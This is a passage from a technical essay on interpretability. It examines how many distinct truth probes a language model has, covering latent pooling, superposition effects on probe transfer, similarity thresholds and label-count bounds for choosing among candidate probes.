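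Pooling also helps when a general latent has split. Suppose ten topic latents have replaced $t$, all equally similar to it, and each probe's sparse rebuild may use only three of them. Any three are equally good, so tiny differences between two nearly identical probes could decide which ones each rebuild uses. If the choices were random, the two rebuilds would share no latents 29% of the time. Treating the ten latents as one group would give an overlap of 1.

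Pooling latents whose directions have a cosine above some threshold gives results that are sensitive to the threshold. A's latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both $t$ and $g$, and B's has the same with $t$ and $s$, so a threshold of 0.7 would link all five latents into one group, while a threshold of 0.75 would link none. Breaking combined latents into parts avoids this problem but requires deciding which latents are the parts. We can't assume that the parts are always in the smaller dictionary, because Peng and colleagues found mixtures in medium-sized dictionaries that split into separate latents in larger ones.

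A useful comparison would therefore include the overlap at several dictionary sizes, before and after pooling, and how much of each probe the dictionaries capture. If the pooled overlap stays high and the dictionaries capture most of both probes, the probes probably share a component. If only the unpooled overlap falls as the dictionaries grow, the likely cause is splitting or the appearance of combined latents. A pooled overlap near zero at every size would be fairly good evidence of separate features, especially if it held for several random seeds.

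No published test of this kind seems to exist for truth probes. Azizian and colleagues compared coordinates rather than latents, so we can't tell from their overlaps how the result changes with dictionary size.

### Probes trained on different combinations of features

Two probes can also have different directions because each has learned to cancel out interference from different features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this under superposition. In its simplest case, three features $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ share two dimensions, and the correct label depends only on whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. In the training data, $z_1$ is active only together with $z_2$. A probe can do well on that data by relying partly on $z_2$, then fail on test data where $z_1$ is active with $z_3$.

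They didn't compare two probes with each other, but a small extension of their case shows what would happen. Let the activation vector be

$$y = z_1 (1, 0) + z_2 (0, 1) + z_3 (0.8, 0.6)$$

One researcher trains a probe on texts where only $z_1$ and $z_2$ are active, and the direction $(1, 0)$ gives exactly $z_1$. Another trains a probe on texts where only $z_1$ and $z_3$ are active, and the direction $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ gives exactly $z_1$ because the two contributions from $z_3$ cancel: $0.8 - \tfrac{4}{3} \times 0.6 = 0$.

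Each probe returns exactly $z_1$ on its own data, but their cosine similarity is only 0.6, and each fails on the other's data. If $z_1 = 0.2$ and $z_3 = 0.8$, the first probe returns 0.84 instead of 0.2. If $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_2 = 0.6$, the second returns 0.1 instead of 0.9. No single direction gives exactly $z_1$ on both kinds of text.

If $z_1$ is truth and the others are topics, someone who saw these probes fail to transfer might wrongly conclude that the model has two truth features. So poor transfer is ambiguous even when both probes are accurate and neither has a defect that its own training data could reveal. The explanation can't be quite this simple for the domains that Ying and colleagues studied, because a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

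Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the problem could be common. For a model with a million features, 100 of them active at once, they estimate that a nonlinear method could recover the active features from about 920 dimensions, while linear probes would need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. These figures are rough because they come from theoretical scaling laws.

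A better method would recover the features before comparing probes. On artificial data with up to 10,000 features, a method that searched for the best sparse combination of features for each input was about 97% accurate on new combinations when it was given the correct feature directions. When it had to learn the directions, it was about 92% accurate with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for linear probes, but it did worse than the probes with many more features. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly. Replacing their encoders with this per-input search didn't help much, because many of the directions in their dictionaries were wrong. Support overlap measured in such a dictionary could therefore be wrong too, even if the latents are pooled carefully.

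It is unclear how much of this applies to real truth probes. The tests on language models used new texts, but with the same kinds of combinations of concepts as in training, and the methods performed almost equally well. On Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the better search, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts. Truth would suit such a benchmark, since researchers can easily generate true and false statements for chosen combinations of topic, language and negation.

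### Similarity thresholds and the number of groups

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of similarity, the count would still depend on where they drew the line. Take three probes P, Q and R, with these cosines:

- P and Q: 0.9
- Q and R: 0.6
- P and R: 0.5

If two probes must have a cosine of at least 0.95 to count as the same, there are three groups. A threshold of 0.7, which several studies of dictionaries use to match latents, gives two groups, one of which contains only R. A threshold of 0.5 gives one group.

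A threshold of 0.55 is worse because P matches Q and Q matches R, but P doesn't match R, so the number of groups depends on how we define a group. There is one group if a chain of matches is enough, but there are two if every pair in a group must match, and Q could then belong with either P or R. The Mahalanobis cosine has the same problem, as does any measure of similarity that comes in degrees.

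Requiring exact label agreement avoids this problem, because if P agrees with Q on every statement in a set, and Q agrees with R, then P agrees with R. Lee and colleagues use this method, treating two classifiers as the same if they make identical predictions on a chosen set of unlabeled examples. This gives a definite count for each set, but a single disagreement puts two classifiers in different groups, so adding examples can raise the count but never lower it. Real probes make some random errors, so on a large set almost every probe would form its own group. Allowing a few disagreements would require a threshold again.

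Choosing a threshold for when two probes count as tracking the same feature resembles choosing the grain of a dictionary. A threshold can be reasonable for some purpose, but the probes alone don't determine it.

### How many labels a longer list needs

If the extra information in Burns's plan consists of trusted labels, the length of the list of candidates matters surprisingly little.

Suppose one of $N$ candidates is right about every statement, and each of the others is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of statements. We draw $m$ statements at random, have someone label them correctly, and discard any candidate that gets one wrong.

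1. A rival survives one label with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$.
2. It survives all $m$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. There are $N - 1$ rivals, so the probability that any of them survives is at most $(N-1)e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
4. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln\big((N-1)/\delta\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

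The next table gives the number of labels for $\delta = 0.05$, a 95% chance of discarding every rival.

| Candidates | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 41 | 410 |
| 64 | 15 | 72 | 714 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 100 | 993 |
| 1,048,576 | 34 | 169 | 1,686 |

Going from 4 candidates to 64 takes only 31 more labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Roger's million or so combinations of twenty directions, in the last row, need only 169 labels. Once the list has more than a few candidates, doubling it adds at most about 7 labels at this error rate, apart from rounding. Counting two probes as one therefore makes little difference to the number of labels needed.

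The rivals' error rate matters much more. A rival unrelated to truth, such as the "Banana" feature, is wrong on about half of the statements, so it is easy to eliminate. For this case, lecture notes from ISTA, an Austrian research institute, use the exact survival probability of $1/2^m$, which lowers the number of labels needed for 64 candidates from 15 to 11.

Choosing which statements to label can further reduce the number of labels needed. Jamieson (2010), in *Realizable Active Learning Notes*, defines the version space as the set of candidates that fit all the labels so far. If there is always a statement that splits this set in half, 64 candidates need only six labels, which matches Burns's count of $\log_2 N$ bits. In the worst case, each label rules out only one candidate, and 63 labels are needed.

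Lee and colleagues used a similar strategy to choose between two image classifiers, one of which relied on the wrong part of the image. Labeling the one image on which the two disagreed most was enough to pick the better classifier. They report that labeling 32 randomly chosen images also worked.

The requirement that one candidate is always right is unrealistic for probes. For the case where none is perfect, Lee and colleagues prove that

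$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. With $\Delta = 0.1$, this gives 1,016 labels for 4 candidates and 1,570 for 64. That is over twenty times as many as before, but the number of candidates still makes only a modest difference.

The count matters more for finding the candidates. Lee and colleagues tested their method on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the training data. They trained either two or four classifiers at once and pushed them to give unrelated answers on new images. For each picture, they measured how accurately the best classifier tracked it. With two classifiers, the accuracies were 98%, 67%, 63% and 52%. With four, they were 99%, 75%, 66% and 53%, where 50% is chance. Having more classifiers helped,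 but none of them really learned the hardest picture. A search for truth-like features could miss one in the same way, and adding labels would not help, because labels can only be used to choose among the candidates already found.

### Near-duplicates and statements nobody can label

There is little reason to collect the extra labels needed to tell near-duplicates apart. By the formula, if a rival is wrong on only one statement in a thousand, choosing reliably among four candidates takes 4,095 labels. But choosing that rival by mistake adds only one error per thousand statements.

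Lecture notes from Princeton University express the same argument as a limit on error. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, any candidate that fits all $m$ labels has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For 64 candidates and 72 labels this is about 10%, however similar the candidates are, so one doesn't have to decide which are duplicates.

All of this assumes that the probe will be used on the same kinds of statements as the labeled ones. That assumption fails for questions that people can't check. Suppose that one candidate tracks truth and another tracks what experts believe. They might differ on 0.1% of the statements that people can label and on 30% of the questions at the frontier of research. They would look like near-duplicates by the measures above, and a few hundred labels would probably not separate them. But choosing the probe that tracks expert belief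 would give wrong answers to 30% of the frontier questions.

If the two probes agree on every statement that people can label, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and no number of labels is enough to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that do equally well on their training data, and their method needs either a few labels from the new kind of data or some other information. Probes A and B are an extreme example, since they agree on every statement when the topic features are small but on only half when the topic features are large.

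Unlabeled statements can at least show whether the choice between two probes matters. We can run both probes on hard questions and count how often they disagree, without knowing any of the answers. If they disagree on 30% of the questions, at least one of them is wrong on at least 15%. If they agree on all of them, it doesn't matter which one we use, though both may be wrong. This suggests a practical rule that two probes count as the same for a given use if they agree on the unlabeled statements it involves. The rule would separate a probe for truth from a probe for expert opinion even if they matched on every labeled test.

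Choosing between two probes that disagree on such questions takes evidence other than labels. Lee and colleagues suggest looking at what each classifier relies on. They trained two classifiers on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, then highlighted the parts that mattered to each. One image showed that one classifier used the digit and the other used the photograph. They knew the photograph was supposed to determine the label, so they could choose between the classifiers without new labels.

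Decomposing a probe into latents might do the same for truth. In the worked example, it would show that A depends partly on geography, which is a reason to prefer a probe for $t$ alone. Distinguishing a latent for truth from one for expert opinion would be harder. People usually work out what a latent represents from the texts on which it fires, and these two might fire together on every text that people can check.
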